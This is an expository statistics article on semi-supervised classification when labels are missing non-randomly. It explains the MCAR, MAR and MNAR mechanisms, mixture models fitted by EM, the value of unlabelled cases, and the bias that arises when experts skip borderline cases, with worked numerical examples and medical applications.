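# Semi-supervised learning when the labelled cases are not a random sample

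## Why might the labelled cases differ from the unlabelled ones?

Semi-supervised learning is a branch of statistics and machine learning that fits a model to a usually small set of labelled cases, whose class someone has recorded, and a usually much larger set of unlabelled cases. It exists because cases are often easier to measure than to classify. For example, a hospital archive may hold thousands of scans when its radiologists only have time to read a few hundred.

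Ahfock and McLachlan (2019), in *On missing label patterns in semi-supervised learning*, give the example of doctors sorting MRI scans into three piles: tumour present, no tumour present, and unknown. The features of a scan, written x, are the numbers that the data set holds about it, such as the brightness of some region. Its class, z, is whether a tumour is actually present. A label is a record of the class, and the scans in the first two piles make up the labelled subset. Scans in the "unknown" pile also have a class, so "unknown" is a missing label, not a third class. The indicator m equals 1 when the label is missing and 0 otherwise.

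Sportisse, Schmutz and colleagues (2023) note in *Are labels informative in semi-supervised learning?* that most semi-supervised methods assume features and classes have the same distribution in the labelled and unlabelled cases. This is hard to believe for the MRI scans, because the labelled images are presumably the easy ones and the "unknown" group contains those without clear evidence either way.

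### Three kinds of missing label

The standard vocabulary for such gaps goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin, who asked in *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) when an analyst may ignore the process that makes data missing. For methods based on the likelihood (the probability of the observed data, read as a function of the model's parameters), ignoring that process requires that the data be "missing at random" and that the parameters of the missing-data process be distinct from those of the data.

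The terms have changed a little since Rubin's 1976 paper. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, point out that Rubin's definition concerns only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, whereas most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. They also note that the 1976 paper never mentions "missing completely at random", now the best-known of the terms. When features are always present and only labels can be missing, the stronger modern definitions are quite simple. Each describes the missing-label mechanism, the rule or probability that decides which cases go unlabelled.

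Labels are missing completely at random (MCAR) if the chance of a gap is the same for every case:

Pr(m = 1 | x, z) = γ, a constant.

A radiologist who reads 300 scans drawn by lot from an archive of 3,000 produces gaps of this kind, with γ = 0.9.

Labels are missing at random (MAR) if the chance of a gap may depend on the features but, given the features, does not depend on the class:

Pr(m = 1 | x, z) = Pr(m = 1 | x).

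Sportisse and colleagues give the example of a doctor who is less likely to label analyses of poor quality. If the features include the quality, and nothing else affects the doctor's decision, the labels are MAR. The name is unfortunate, since the missing labels need not be random in the everyday sense. For example, a rule that no scan below a certain resolution gets a label is also MAR. MCAR is the special case of MAR in which the features don't affect which cases are labelled either.

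Labels are missing not at random (MNAR) in all remaining situations, that is, if for some values of x

Pr(m = 1 | x, z = 1) ≠ Pr(m = 1 | x, z = 2).

If doctors label sick patients first, the labelled cases will include a larger share of sick patients than the unlabelled ones. Two patients with identical features may then differ in their chance of being labelled, because only one of them is ill.

Bayes' rule shows how the labelled subset then differs from the rest. Among cases that share the same features x, the odds of class 1 against class 2 in the labelled subset are

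(odds among all cases with features x) × Pr(m = 0 | x, z = 1) / Pr(m = 0 | x, z = 2).

Under MAR the last fraction equals 1. The labelled and unlabelled cases may lie in quite different parts of the feature space, but wherever both occur they have the same mix of classes. Under MNAR the fraction differs from 1 for at least some feature values, and at those values the labelled scans give the wrong class mix for unlabelled scans with the same features.

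### Mixture models, posterior probabilities and entropy

To say that a case is hard to classify, one needs a model of the classes. A mixture model gives each class its own distribution of features and treats the data as a blend of these. With two classes, in proportions π₁ and π₂ that add up to 1, and with feature densities f₁ and f₂, the density of the features over all cases is

f(x) = π₁f₁(x) + π₂f₂(x).

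Statisticians usually fit such a model by an iterative procedure, the EM algorithm. Once they have it, Bayes' rule supplies the posterior class probability, the probability that a case with features x belongs to class 1:

τ₁(x) = π₁f₁(x) / f(x), with τ₂(x) = 1 − τ₁(x).

Ahfock and McLachlan measure the difficulty of a case by the Shannon entropy of these probabilities,

e(x) = −τ₁(x) log τ₁(x) − τ₂(x) log τ₂(x).

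With two classes and natural logarithms, entropy ranges from 0, when the class is certain, to log 2 ≈ 0.693, when both classes are equally probable. The maximum for g classes is log g. Cases near the boundary between classes have high entropy.

A small artificial example is enough to show all of this with numbers. Two classes are equally common. There is a single feature x, which follows a normal distribution with variance 1 in both classes, with mean +1 in class 1 and mean −1 in class 2. Because the classes are equally common, the proportions cancel and the log-odds of class 1 depend only on the two densities:

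log [τ₁(x) / τ₂(x)] = [(x + 1)² − (x − 1)²] / 2 = 2x.

The true log-odds are thus a straight line through the origin with slope 2, and the boundary lies at x = 0.

| Posterior probability of class 1 | Log-odds | Value of x | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.10 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.30 | 0.056 |

Entropy falls slowly at first and is still nearly half its maximum at a posterior of 0.9, which many people would consider settled. The classes also overlap a good deal. About 52% of cases have x between −1.1 and 1.1, where the more likely class has a posterior below 0.9. The best possible classifier picks class 1 whenever x is positive, and it gets 16% of cases wrong.

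### When the expert skips the hard cases

Suppose an expert tends to leave the high-entropy cases unlabelled. Wang, Wu and McLachlan (2026), in *Learning from Uncertainty-dependent Missing Labels for Semi-supervised Classification*, describe this habit with a logistic curve, in which the log-odds of a missing label are α₀ + α₁e(x). If α₀ = −3 and α₁ = 6, for instance, the expert in the artificial example skips 76% of the cases at x = 0, 26% of those at x = 1.1 and 7% of those at x = 2.3. The labelled subset then contains few borderline cases, and yet the labels are MAR. The entropy is a function of x alone, so once x is known the class has no further influence on whether the expert skips. (Rubin's second condition does fail here, because the entropy depends on the parameters of the mixture model itself.)

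All this assumes that the expert judged the case from x alone. Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, stress that MAR and MNAR are defined relative to a particular set of variables. The same missing values can be MAR in one data set and MNAR in another that lacks a column.

Adding one variable to the artificial example shows this. Suppose the doctor also knows w, perhaps a score for the symptoms each patient described. Like x, w is normal with variance 1 and has mean +1 in class 1 and −1 in class 2, and it is independent of x within each class. The doctor's log-odds are then 2x + 2w. Suppose also that the doctor skips every patient whose log-odds lie between −2 and 2, so that the likelier class has a posterior below about 0.88. If the data set holds both x and w, the labels are MAR.

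If w is deleted from the data, the labels become MNAR. Among patients with x = 1, the doctor skipped those with w between −2 and 0, which was 16% of those in class 1 and 68% of those in class 2. The doctor's rule doesn't use the class, but a patient whose x suggests class 1 is a hard case only if w suggests class 2, and w mostly does so when the patient belongs to class 2. As a result, class 1 makes up 95% of the labelled patients with x = 1 and 63% of the unlabelled ones, compared with 88% of all patients with x = 1.

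If the expert skips hard cases, the missing labels could be MAR or MNAR. They are MAR if the recorded features contain everything that made the cases hard, and generally MNAR if the expert saw something relevant to the class that is not in the data. The second situation must be common in medicine, since doctors usually meet their patients and the data set does not record those meetings.

### Other reasons for gaps

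Labels are most commonly missing because labelling takes time and money, and in medicine it can require an invasive test. These constraints explain why labels are scarce, but not which cases go without them. If the cases to label are chosen at random, the labels are MCAR. In active learning, the cases chosen are those where the current classifier's predictions are least certain, so the hard cases have labels and the easy ones lack them, the opposite of the doctor's pattern. The labels are still MAR as long as the choice is based on recorded features.

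In many settings, a case is labelled only if somebody decides to test it. Machine-learning researchers call this problem selective labels, and a closely related problem in diagnostic medicine has long been called verification bias. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, study models that predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction of blood flow to the heart, from an electrocardiogram (ECG). A firm diagnosis requires an invasive examination of the arteries. Doctors choose patients for it partly on symptoms and blood markers that an ECG does not contain, so the labels are missing not at random (MNAR) relative to the ECG.

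The simulation in the same paper gives an idea of the size of the effect. It includes a form of disease that leaves no trace on the ECG but does produce other clinical signs. With testing fully targeted, its settings imply that doctors test about 82% of the patients who have this hidden disease and the least suspicious ECG, against 14% of patients with the same ECG who do not have it. The odds of hidden disease among the tested are then six times what they are among all patients with that ECG. At the most suspicious ECG doctors test 90% of both groups and the distortion vanishes. In real hospital data, three models trained on tested patients ranked such patients fairly well by risk, but ranked the untested worse than chance. (For the untested the comparison had to use a stand-in outcome, major cardiac events within 30 days.)

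Sometimes the decision makes the label impossible to know. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) study which of 2,497 patients hospitalised after cardiac arrest would have recovered under continued treatment. Nobody can know for 1,429 of them, mostly because doctors withdrew or limited life support or because another fatal event, such as organ failure, came first. The decision to withdraw life support reflects the doctors' own forecast of recovery, and may also reflect unrecorded bedside observations.

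In courts and banks, too, the decision determines which cases are labelled. A court that denies bail never learns how the defendant would have behaved on release, and a bank, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) mentions, does not observe repayment on a loan it refused. If the judge or the bank followed a written rule based only on recorded features, the labels would be MAR, although a strict cut-off would leave whole regions of the feature space without labels. However, human decision-makers commonly also use information that is not recorded. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) treats this as the central difficulty.

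The popularity of a class can also affect which cases are labelled. When researchers collect tagged photographs from the web, the tags depend on what people like and recognise. *On Non-Random Missing Labels in Semi-Supervised Learning* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2022) notes that people tag a Chihuahua more readily than a leatherback turtle. This is one of the clearest cases of MNAR, because the chance of a label depends on the class itself.

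Labellers may also disagree, and then the analyst has to decide what counts as a label. One data set that Ahfock and McLachlan analyse contains colonoscopy videos of 152 lesions, each of which seven doctors judged benign or malignant. They treat a lesion as labelled if at least six doctors agreed, which leaves 24 without a label. Comparisons between two chatbot answers can also end up without a label when people cannot agree on the better one. Even if labellers disagree because the cases are hard, the labels may not be MAR. The seven doctors watched the videos, while the classification model used only four numbers, selected from 700 that software had extracted from the videos. Whether the labels are MAR relative to those four numbers depends on whether the numbers capture what the doctors disagreed about.

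## How does a mixture model learn from unlabelled cases?

A mixture model describes features and classes together, so it assigns a probability density to any case, with or without a label. A labelled case is a pair (x, z), and its density is π_z f_z(x), the proportion of its class times the density of its features within that class. For an unlabelled case only x is available, and its density is the blend π₁f₁(x) + π₂f₂(x). If the cases are independent, their densities multiply and the logarithms add up:

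log L(θ) = Σ log[π_z f_z(x)] over the labelled cases + Σ log[π₁f₁(x) + π₂f₂(x)] over the unlabelled cases.

Here θ stands for all the parameters of the mixture, such as the class proportions, means and variances. This is the ignoring likelihood, which omits the full likelihood's term for why labels are missing. Ahfock and McLachlan (2019) note in *An Apparent Paradox* that omitting this term can lose information even if the labels are MAR.

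Unlabelled cases influence the fit through the second sum, which is large when the blended density is high where those cases lie. Parameters that put both classes far from a dense cluster of unlabelled cases therefore have a low likelihood, even if they fit the labelled cases perfectly.

### The EM algorithm, with one step by hand

If every case had a label, the best estimates for normal classes would be simple averages. The sum inside the second logarithm rules out such a direct solution. The EM (expectation–maximisation) algorithm, which Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin published in 1977, gets around this by alternating between two easy steps:

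1. Choose starting values for the parameters, for example the labelled-only fit, which discards the unlabelled cases.
2. E-step: with the current parameters, compute the posterior class probabilities τ₁(x) and τ₂(x) of each unlabelled case. These are its weights in the two classes. A labelled case has weight 1 in its own class and 0 in the other.
3. M-step: re-estimate the parameters as if each case were split between the classes according to its weights. The new mean of a class is the weighted average of x, and its new proportion is the sum of its weights divided by the number of cases.
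4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood hardly rises any more.

*Semi-supervised Gaussian mixture modelling with a missing-data mechanism in R* (Lyu, Ahfock and colleagues, 2023) gives the formulas for any number of normally distributed classes, each with its own covariance matrix.

Seven cases are enough for a worked example. Two labelled cases of class A lie at 2 and 3, two of class B lie at −2 and −3, and three unlabelled cases lie at 0.5, 1 and −1. To keep the arithmetic short, both classes have a known variance of 1 and are known to be equally common, so only the two means need estimating. The labelled-only fit puts them at +2.5 and −2.5. With these means the log-odds of class A are 5x, which gives the following weights:

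| Unlabelled case | Log-odds of A | Weight in A | Weight in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.924 | 0.076 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| −1 | −5 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

The M-step then computes two weighted averages:

new mean of A = (2 + 3 + 0.924 × 0.5 + 0.993 × 1 − 0.007 × 1) / (2 + 0.924 + 0.993 + 0.007) ≈ 1.64,

new mean of B = (−2 − 3 + 0.076 × 0.5 + 0.007 × 1 − 0.993 × 1) / (2 + 0.076 + 0.007 + 0.993) ≈ −1.93.

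Both means move inward because the unlabelled cases all lie between the two labelled groups. Class A's mean moves further because that class gains nearly two extra cases, while class B gains only about one. The boundary between the classes shifts from 0 to about −0.15. The posterior probabilities also become less extreme. For the case at −1, the probability of class B falls from 0.993 to 0.955.

This step raises the log of the ignoring likelihood from −15.94 to −13.98. Further rounds change little, and the means settle at about 1.62 and −1.93.

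The likelihood can never fall from one round to the next. For any weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1,

log[π₁f₁(x) + π₂f₂(x)] ≥ w₁ log[π₁f₁(x)/w₁] + w₂ log[π₂f₂(x)/w₂],

with equality when the weights are the posterior class probabilities. The E-step chooses the weights that make the two sides equal at the current parameters. The M-step then finds the parameters that maximise the right-hand side plus the labelled term, and the likelihood must rise by at least as much. However, this only guarantees a climb to some local peak, so the starting values can matter.

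### Hard assignment and the names of the classes

The basic idea is older than EM. In *Estimation of Classification Rules from Partially Classified Data*, McLachlan and Ahfock (2020) trace it to a 1966 comment by the statistician C. A. B. Smith. Smith considered an unlabelled sample with two peaks. One could cut it at the low point between the peaks, compute a classification rule from the two parts, use the rule to improve the division, and repeat. He knew of no theory about the effect of "lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps" in this way.

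In 1975 McLachlan analysed the iterative procedure for a sample that also contains a modest number of labelled cases. He showed that, for two normal classes with the same covariance matrix and equal, known proportions, the expected error rate falls in every round and approaches the best possible rate if the number of unlabelled cases is unlimited. His simulations with finite samples suggested that a single round improves on the rule fitted to the labelled cases alone.

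McLachlan's procedure assigned each unlabelled case outright to the likelier class, which is now called training on pseudo-labels. In the seven-case example, this would put the means at 1.625 and −2, close to the EM result. But in general, hard assignment gives inconsistent estimates, which stay wrong however many cases there are. The earlier artificial example, with class means of +1 and −1, shows why. If every case with a positive x goes to class 1, the average of these cases is 1.17, because the assignment has removed class 1's cases on the negative side and added class 2's cases on the positive side. When the classes are equally common, the errors in the two means are equal and opposite, so the boundary stays in the right place. When the proportions are unequal, the boundary generally moves. EM avoids this problem by using fractional weights.

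Neither method can learn from unlabelled cases alone which class is which, because swapping the parameters of the two classes leaves the likelihood unchanged when there are no labels. Nigam, McCallum and colleagues (2000), in *Text Classification from Labeled and Unlabeled Documents using EM*, describe the extreme case of unlimited unlabelled data from two normally distributed classes. The unlabelled cases then determine both components completely, and labels are needed only to match the components to the classes. The chance of matching them the wrong way round falls exponentially with the number of labelled cases. In the artificial example, this happens with probability Φ(−√n) for a random labelled sample of size n, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The probability is 16% for one label, 2.3% for four and 0.13% for nine.

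### How much is an unlabelled case worth?

Real samples are finite, and an unlabelled case is then worth less than a labelled one. How much less depends on the overlap between the classes. By Bayes' rule, the density of a labelled case splits into two factors:

π_z f_z(x) = τ_z(x) × f(x).

The first factor is the probability of the class given the features, and the second is the density of the features alone. When a case has no label, only the second factor remains.

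Statisticians measure such a loss with the Fisher information, the expected curvature of the log-likelihood at the true parameters. Where the information is high, the estimates vary little from sample to sample. In 1978 Terence O'Neill worked out the loss for two normal classes with a common covariance matrix. The log-odds are then linear, β₀ + β₁x, and the best classifier depends only on β = (β₀, β₁). As Ahfock and McLachlan report his result, the ignoring likelihood contains the following information about β:

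I_partial(β) = I_complete(β) − γ I_logistic(β).

I_complete is the information the same sample would contain if every case were labelled, and γ is the share of cases that are unlabelled. I_logistic is the information that all the labels would add once the features are known. It is also the information that logistic regression, which models only the class given the features, would extract from a fully labelled sample.

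The information in a label at x is proportional to τ₁(x)τ₂(x), the product of the two classes' posterior probabilities. This product is 0.25 at the boundary, 0.09 where the likelier class has a posterior probability of 0.9, and 0.01 where that probability is 0.99. A missing label therefore removes the most information near the boundary. In *Favourable Missingness in Semi-Supervised Classification for Exponential Mixture Models*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) find the same for classes with exponential distributions, which are skewed and allow only positive values. If the classes overlap heavily, many cases lie near the boundary and the labels hold most of the information.

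To turn information into accuracy, Ahfock and McLachlan compare excess error rates. The excess error of a fitted classifier is its expected error rate minus that of the best possible classifier. They define the relative efficiency of a partially labelled sample as

(excess error with all labels present) / (excess error with some labels missing),

for the same large number of cases. McLachlan and Ahfock credit the calculation for a wholly unlabelled sample with one feature to Ganesalingam and McLachlan (1978), and the extension to several features and any share of missing labels to O'Neill. The third column below gives their efficiencies for equally common classes. Class separation is the distance between the class means in standard deviations, so the artificial example has a separation of 2.

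| Class separation | Error of the best classifier | Efficiency with no labels | Fully labelled sample equivalent to 100 labelled + 900 unlabelled cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.0051 | 105 |
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.1008 | 191 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.3592 | 423 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.6580 | 692 |

An efficiency of 0.10 means that the excess error, the amount by which the expected error rate exceeds the best possible rate, is about ten times as large without labels as with them. It can still be small. In the artificial example, the best possible error rate is 15.87%. Training on 1,000 fully labelled cases gives an expected error rate of about 15.89%, and training on the same cases without labels gives about 16.11%, provided someone specifies which component is which. Because excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, it would take about 9,900 unlabelled cases to do as well as the 1,000 labelled ones.

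The last column follows from the same theory. If one drops the information in the pattern of gaps from Ahfock and McLachlan's formula for equally common classes, what remains is

efficiency = 1 − γ(4 + Δ²) E[τ₁(x)τ₂(x)],

where Δ is the class separation and E denotes the average over all cases. The efficiency falls in a straight line as γ rises, so each unlabelled case counts for a fixed fraction of a labelled one, namely the efficiency with no labels. At a separation of 2, ten unlabelled cases are worth about one labelled case. At a separation of 1 it takes almost 200.

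Unlabelled cases are thus worth least when classification is hardest. They are also worth less when one class is rare. If one class makes up 10% of cases, the efficiency at a separation of 2 drops from 0.10 to 0.06.

All these figures assume that the mixture model is correct and that the labels are MCAR, so that the pattern of missing labels carries no information. An expert who skips the hard cases violates the second assumption. The missing labels are then the most informative ones, so the loss per missing label is larger than the table implies. But the pattern of missing labels now carries information about where the boundary lies, which a likelihood that ignores the pattern does not use.

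### An application to text

Nigam and colleagues showed that the method can help even when the model is plainly too simple. They sorted articles from internet discussion groups by the group they came from. Their mixture model gave each group its own word frequencies and treated the words of an article as independent draws. In their example of how the method works, the few labelled documents show that "homework" is typical of one class. EM then gives high weights in that class to the unlabelled documents that contain "homework". If many of these also contain "lecture", the next M-step makes "lecture" a sign of the class too, even if it never appeared in a labelled document.

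With 40 labelled articles, two per group, adding unlabelled articles raised accuracy from 27% to 43%. To reach 70% accuracy, a classifier needed 2,000 labelled articles on their own, or 600 along with 10,000 unlabelled ones, so about seven unlabelled articles replaced each labelled one in this task.

Nigam and colleagues also warn that EM can lower accuracy when the model does not fit the data. One of their remedies is to give unlabelled cases less weight in the likelihood, but this can reduce accuracy if the model is right. In a simulation by McLachlan and Ahfock with 500 cases from two normal classes, accuracy fell sharply once the weights of the labelled and unlabelled parts were more than slightly unequal.

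More recently, mixture models have been used to estimate how accurate existing classifiers are when few labels are available. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) analyses this problem by modelling the classifiers' scores as a normal mixture. The error in the estimated components shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of unlabelled cases.

### Why a purely discriminative model gains nothing

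A model that describes how the features arise, like the mixture, is generative. A discriminative model describes only the class given the features, p(z | x, φ). Logistic regression is the standard example, and most neural-network classifiers are of this kind. If the features have a distribution p(x | η) with separate parameters η, the density of an unlabelled case is

p(1 | x, φ) p(x | η) + p(2 | x, φ) p(x | η) = p(x | η),

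because the two class probabilities add up to 1. The parameters φ have dropped out, so the unlabelled case has no effect on their estimate.

We can also see this by trying to run EM with logistic regression. EM starts with the curve fitted to the labelled cases and gives each unlabelled case its predicted probabilities as fractional labels. These fractional labels lie exactly on the curve, so refitting returns the same curve.

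Liang, Mukherjee and West (2007), in *The Use of Unlabeled Data in Predictive Modeling*, prove the Bayesian version. If φ and η are independent before the data arrive, they remain independent afterwards, and unlabelled cases are irrelevant to predicting the class. In a mixture model the two sets of parameters overlap. With one feature and variance 1, the log-odds are

log(π₁/π₂) + (μ₁ − μ₂)x − (μ₁² − μ₂²)/2,

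where μ₁ and μ₂ are the class means. The same means and proportions determine the blended density of the features, so any unlabelled case that shifts their estimates also shifts the log-odds.

A discriminative model such as logistic regression uses only the I_logistic part of O'Neill's decomposition, and only from the labelled cases. With a class separation of 2 and equally common classes, logistic regression gets the equivalent of about 90 labelled cases from 100 labelled cases, and 900 unlabelled ones add nothing. The mixture model gets the equivalent of 191 from all 1,000. At a separation of 4 the difference is much larger, 34 against 692, but at a separation of 1 it is small, 99 against 105. Logistic regression has the advantage of assuming only that the log-odds are linear, not that the classes are normal. O'Neill (1994) compared the two approaches in *Mixture or logistic regression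 estimation for discrimination* and concluded that the choice depends on the separation and on the shape of the distributions.

Discriminative methods can use unlabelled cases if they add an assumption that links the features to the classes. *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization* (Mey and Loog, 2019) lists the common assumptions. The cluster assumption is that cases in the same cluster tend to share a class. A closely related assumption is that the boundary between classes runs through a region with few cases.

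Such assumptions usually enter through the training objective. *A Probabilistic Model for Discriminative and Neuro-Symbolic Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) covers methods whose loss function includes a term for the network's predictions on unlabelled cases. Pseudo-labelling, for instance, treats the class with the highest predicted probability as the true label. This favours confident predictions, which tends to push the decision boundary away from regions where unlabelled cases are dense.

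The assumption can easily be false. In the artificial example, the blended density has a single peak at x = 0, where the best boundary lies. A mixture model with the right class distributions can still find that boundary, but a method that puts the boundary in a sparse region would move it away from the peak.

The direction of cause and effect offers some guidance on whether the distribution of the features is likely to be informative about the classes. Mey and Loog describe an argument by Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues, which assumes that the distribution of a cause is unrelated to the process by which it produces its effect. If the features cause the class, as risk factors cause a disease, then knowing more about the distribution of the features does not help to predict the class. If the class causes the features, as a tumour causes bright regions on a scan, it can help. The argument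 supports using unlabelled scans, but does not guarantee that they will improve a particular mixture model.

Unlabelled cases can still help despite the negative result, because that result concerns the estimation of φ, and a good classifier does not always require the true φ. *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* (2019) mentions that unlabelled cases can help choose between several classifiers that all fit the labelled cases. They can also matter when the discriminative model is too simple. If the true boundary is curved and the model allows only straight lines, the line with the fewest errors depends on where most cases lie, and unlabelled cases are evidence about that.

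## How do missing labels on borderline cases bias estimates?

Missing labels on borderline cases can badly bias one estimate without biasing another from the same data. In the artificial example, the class means are +1 and −1, the true log-odds of class 1 are 2x, and the boundary lies at 0. Suppose that every case with |x| > 1 is labelled and no other case is, which leaves 48% of cases unlabelled. The labels are MAR because whether a case is labelled depends only on x. For now, each label gives the true class, as a biopsy would. Unless a sample size is given, the figures below are limits for an unlimited sample, so they measure bias and not chance.

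### What the labelled-only mixture fit gets wrong

The simplest approach is to discard the unlabelled cases and fit two normal classes with a common variance to the rest. The estimated means are then the averages of the labelled cases in each class. In class 1, the labelled cases are the 50% with x above 1 and the 2.3% with x below −1. Their mean is

1 + [φ(0) − φ(2)] / [Φ(0) + Φ(−2)] = 1 + 0.345 / 0.523 ≈ 1.66,

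where φ and Φ are the density and distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A similar calculation gives a variance of about 0.77. Class 2 is the mirror image, with a mean of −1.66. The slope of the log-odds is the difference between the means divided by the variance:

(1.66 + 1.66) / 0.77 ≈ 4.3, instead of 2.

The estimated means are too far apart and the variance is too small, and both errors increase the slope. At x = 0.5, the fitted model gives class 1 a probability of 0.90, but the true probability is 0.73. The model is overconfident in the region that the expert declined to label.

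This may seem odd, because under MAR the labelled cases have the right mix of classes at every x where there are any. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, shows that the selection can indeed cancel out of Bayes' rule. Within the labelled subset, the proportion of class z times its feature density equals

π_z f_z(x) × Pr(m = 0 | x) / Pr(m = 0).

The last two factors are the same for both classes, so they cancel in the posterior probabilities. A model flexible enough to reproduce the truncated densities, including the gap in the middle, would therefore give the right posterior probabilities wherever labels exist. A normal curve can't reproduce the gap, so fitting one to the data on both sides introduces a distortion that doesn't cancel.

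The naive Bayes classifier has a similar weakness because it treats features as independent within each class, and selection can make them dependent even if they were independent before. In *Learning From Labeled And Unlabeled Data* (2011), Chawla and Karakoulas report that on one data set with MAR selection, the performance score of naive Bayes trained on the labelled cases fell from 0.89 to 0.82.

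### When the boundary moves

The boundary stays at 0 in the example only because everything is symmetric. The next table gives the labelled-only fit for some less regular patterns, all with a true slope of 2.

| Unlabelled cases | Share of class 1 | True boundary | Fitted boundary | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x between −1 and 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| x between −2 and 0 | 50% | 0 | −0.36 | 2.0 |
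| x below 0 | 50% | 0 | −0.32 | 1.4 |
| Likelier class has a posterior below 0.88 | 10% | 1.10 | 0.93 | 2.8 |

In the second row, the gap removes 68% of class 2 but only 16% of class 1. Class 1 therefore makes up 73% of the labelled subset, compared with its true share of 50%, and the boundary shifts into class 2's region. The estimated slope happens to be almost right.

In the third row, cases are labelled much as they would be at a hospital that takes biopsies only when the scan looks suspicious. The fitted slope is too low here, so a mixture fitted only to labelled cases is not always overconfident. The direction of the bias depends on where labels are missing.

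The last row shows the result for a rare class when the original rule leaves cases with log-odds between −2 and 2 unlabelled. The class makes up 10% of all cases but only 4% of the labelled ones. In the colonoscopy data, by contrast, Wang and colleagues report that lesions needing resection are overrepresented among the labelled cases, at 31 of 35 (89%) compared with 55 of 76 (72%) overall.

These shifts affect the error rate less than they affect the probabilities. The error rate rises only from 15.9% to 17.4% in the second row and from 7.0% to 7.1% in the last, because cases near the true boundary are almost equally likely to belong to either class. But the difference between 0.73 and 0.90 would matter to anyone using the probabilities to decide which patients need a further test.

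### Logistic regression on the same labelled cases

Logistic regression on the labelled subset recovers the slope of 2. Under MAR the chance of a label cancels from Bayes' rule, so wherever there are labelled cases,

p(z | x, m = 0) = p(z | x).

Logistic regression models only the probability of each class given the features, so it does not matter that cases with some feature values are missing from the labelled subset. If the log-odds are linear in the features, the estimates are consistent, meaning that they approach the true values as the sample grows.

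Zadrozny gives essentially this argument, but also requires every x to have some chance of being labelled. The example violates that condition because cases between −1 and 1 are never labelled. The estimate in that gap therefore depends on the assumption that the log-odds are linear in x. If the true log-odds were curved, the fitted line would follow them where there are labels but could be quite wrong in the gap.

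A consistent estimate can still be imprecise. When about 523 of 1,000 cases have labels, the estimated boundary has a standard error of about 0.11. It would be about 0.07 if the same number of labels were on randomly chosen cases. The clear cases provide only 36% as much information about the boundary's position as a random set of the same size.

Zadrozny also tested the theory on census records. She drew training samples in which people under 30 were nine times as likely to be selected as older people, and measured errors on the whole test set. The extra error from using biased rather than random samples shrank for logistic regression as the training set grew, but the error rate of naive Bayes rose with more of the biased data.

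### The ignoring likelihood on all cases

The ignoring likelihood uses the same normal mixture but also includes the features of the unlabelled cases, which removes the bias if the mixture is correct.

Write q(x) for the true probability that a case with features x has no label. For any parameters θ, define

g_θ = π_z f_z(x) × [1 − q(x)] for a labelled case,

g_θ = [π₁f₁(x) + π₂f₂(x)] × q(x) for an unlabelled case.

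Under MAR, g_θ at the true parameters is the density of what the analyst observes. At any other θ it is still a proper density, because summing over the classes and both values of m gives back f(x), which integrates to 1. Jensen's inequality then gives

E[log g_θ − log g_true] ≤ log E[g_θ / g_true] = 0.

The factors q(x) and 1 − q(x) are the same in g_θ and g_true, so they cancel from the difference of logarithms, leaving only the difference in the ignoring log-likelihood. The true parameters therefore give the highest ignoring likelihood on average, and the estimates converge to them if no other parameters describe the data equally well.

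The proof also covers an expert who skips cases depending on their entropy, and hence on the mixture's parameters, because it holds q(x) fixed at the function the expert actually followed. Ahfock and McLachlan also conclude that ignoring the mechanism in this case is valid but inefficient. Under MNAR, the chance of a missing label differs between classes, so it stays inside the sum over classes for an unlabelled case and does not cancel.

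Labelled cases make up 52% of class 1 and average 1.66. The other 48% are unlabelled, all lie between −1 and 1, and average 0.28. The weighted average of the two groups is exactly 1, the true class mean. In the EM algorithm, the M-step weights each unlabelled case by its posterior probability of belonging to class 1, so if those probabilities are correct, the estimated mean stays at 1.

With 1,000 cases, the standard error of the boundary is about 0.09, compared with 0.11 for logistic regression and 0.045 for a mixture fit with every label present. The modest gain over logistic regression comes from assuming normal classes. If that assumption is false, the estimate can be biased even under MAR. In Wang and colleagues' analysis of misspecified models, the estimates converge to a point where the expected slope of the likelihood is zero, and labelled and unlabelled cases contribute different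 terms to that slope. Changing which cases are labelled can therefore change the estimates, even for the same population.

Using pseudo-labels also removes the protection. Suppose the analyst fits the model to the labelled cases alone, assigns each unlabelled case outright to its likelier class and refits. In the example, this lowers the slope from 4.3 to 2.8, and further rounds change nothing because the boundary is already at 0. The estimated probability at x = 0.5 falls from 0.90 to 0.80, which is still too high.

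Liu, Zachariah and colleagues (2018), in *Reliable Semi-Supervised Learning when Labels are Missing at Random*, warn about this kind of overconfidence. In their two-dimensional illustration, the features form two clusters that do not match the classes. Self-training, which learns from its own pseudo-labels, becomes severely overconfident and classifies poorly where there are only unlabelled cases. They blame the assumption that labelled and unlabelled cases have the same distribution. This is a fair criticism of self-training, but they wrongly extend it to maximum likelihood with EM, which does not need that assumption, as the proof above shows. A mixture whose components do not match the classes would also fail in their illustration, but the cause would be the incorrect form of the model.

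### Withheld truth and expert judgement

So far, some labels have been missing, but every label given has been the true class. Often, however, a label is only an expert's opinion, which changes the results completely.

If the expert still skips cases with |x| < 1 and otherwise records the likelier class, every case above 1 is labelled "class 1" and every case below −1 is labelled "class 2", so the recorded classes separate perfectly. Only 4.4% of these labels are wrong, but the mislabelled cases are exactly the ones that would have shown how much the classes overlap.

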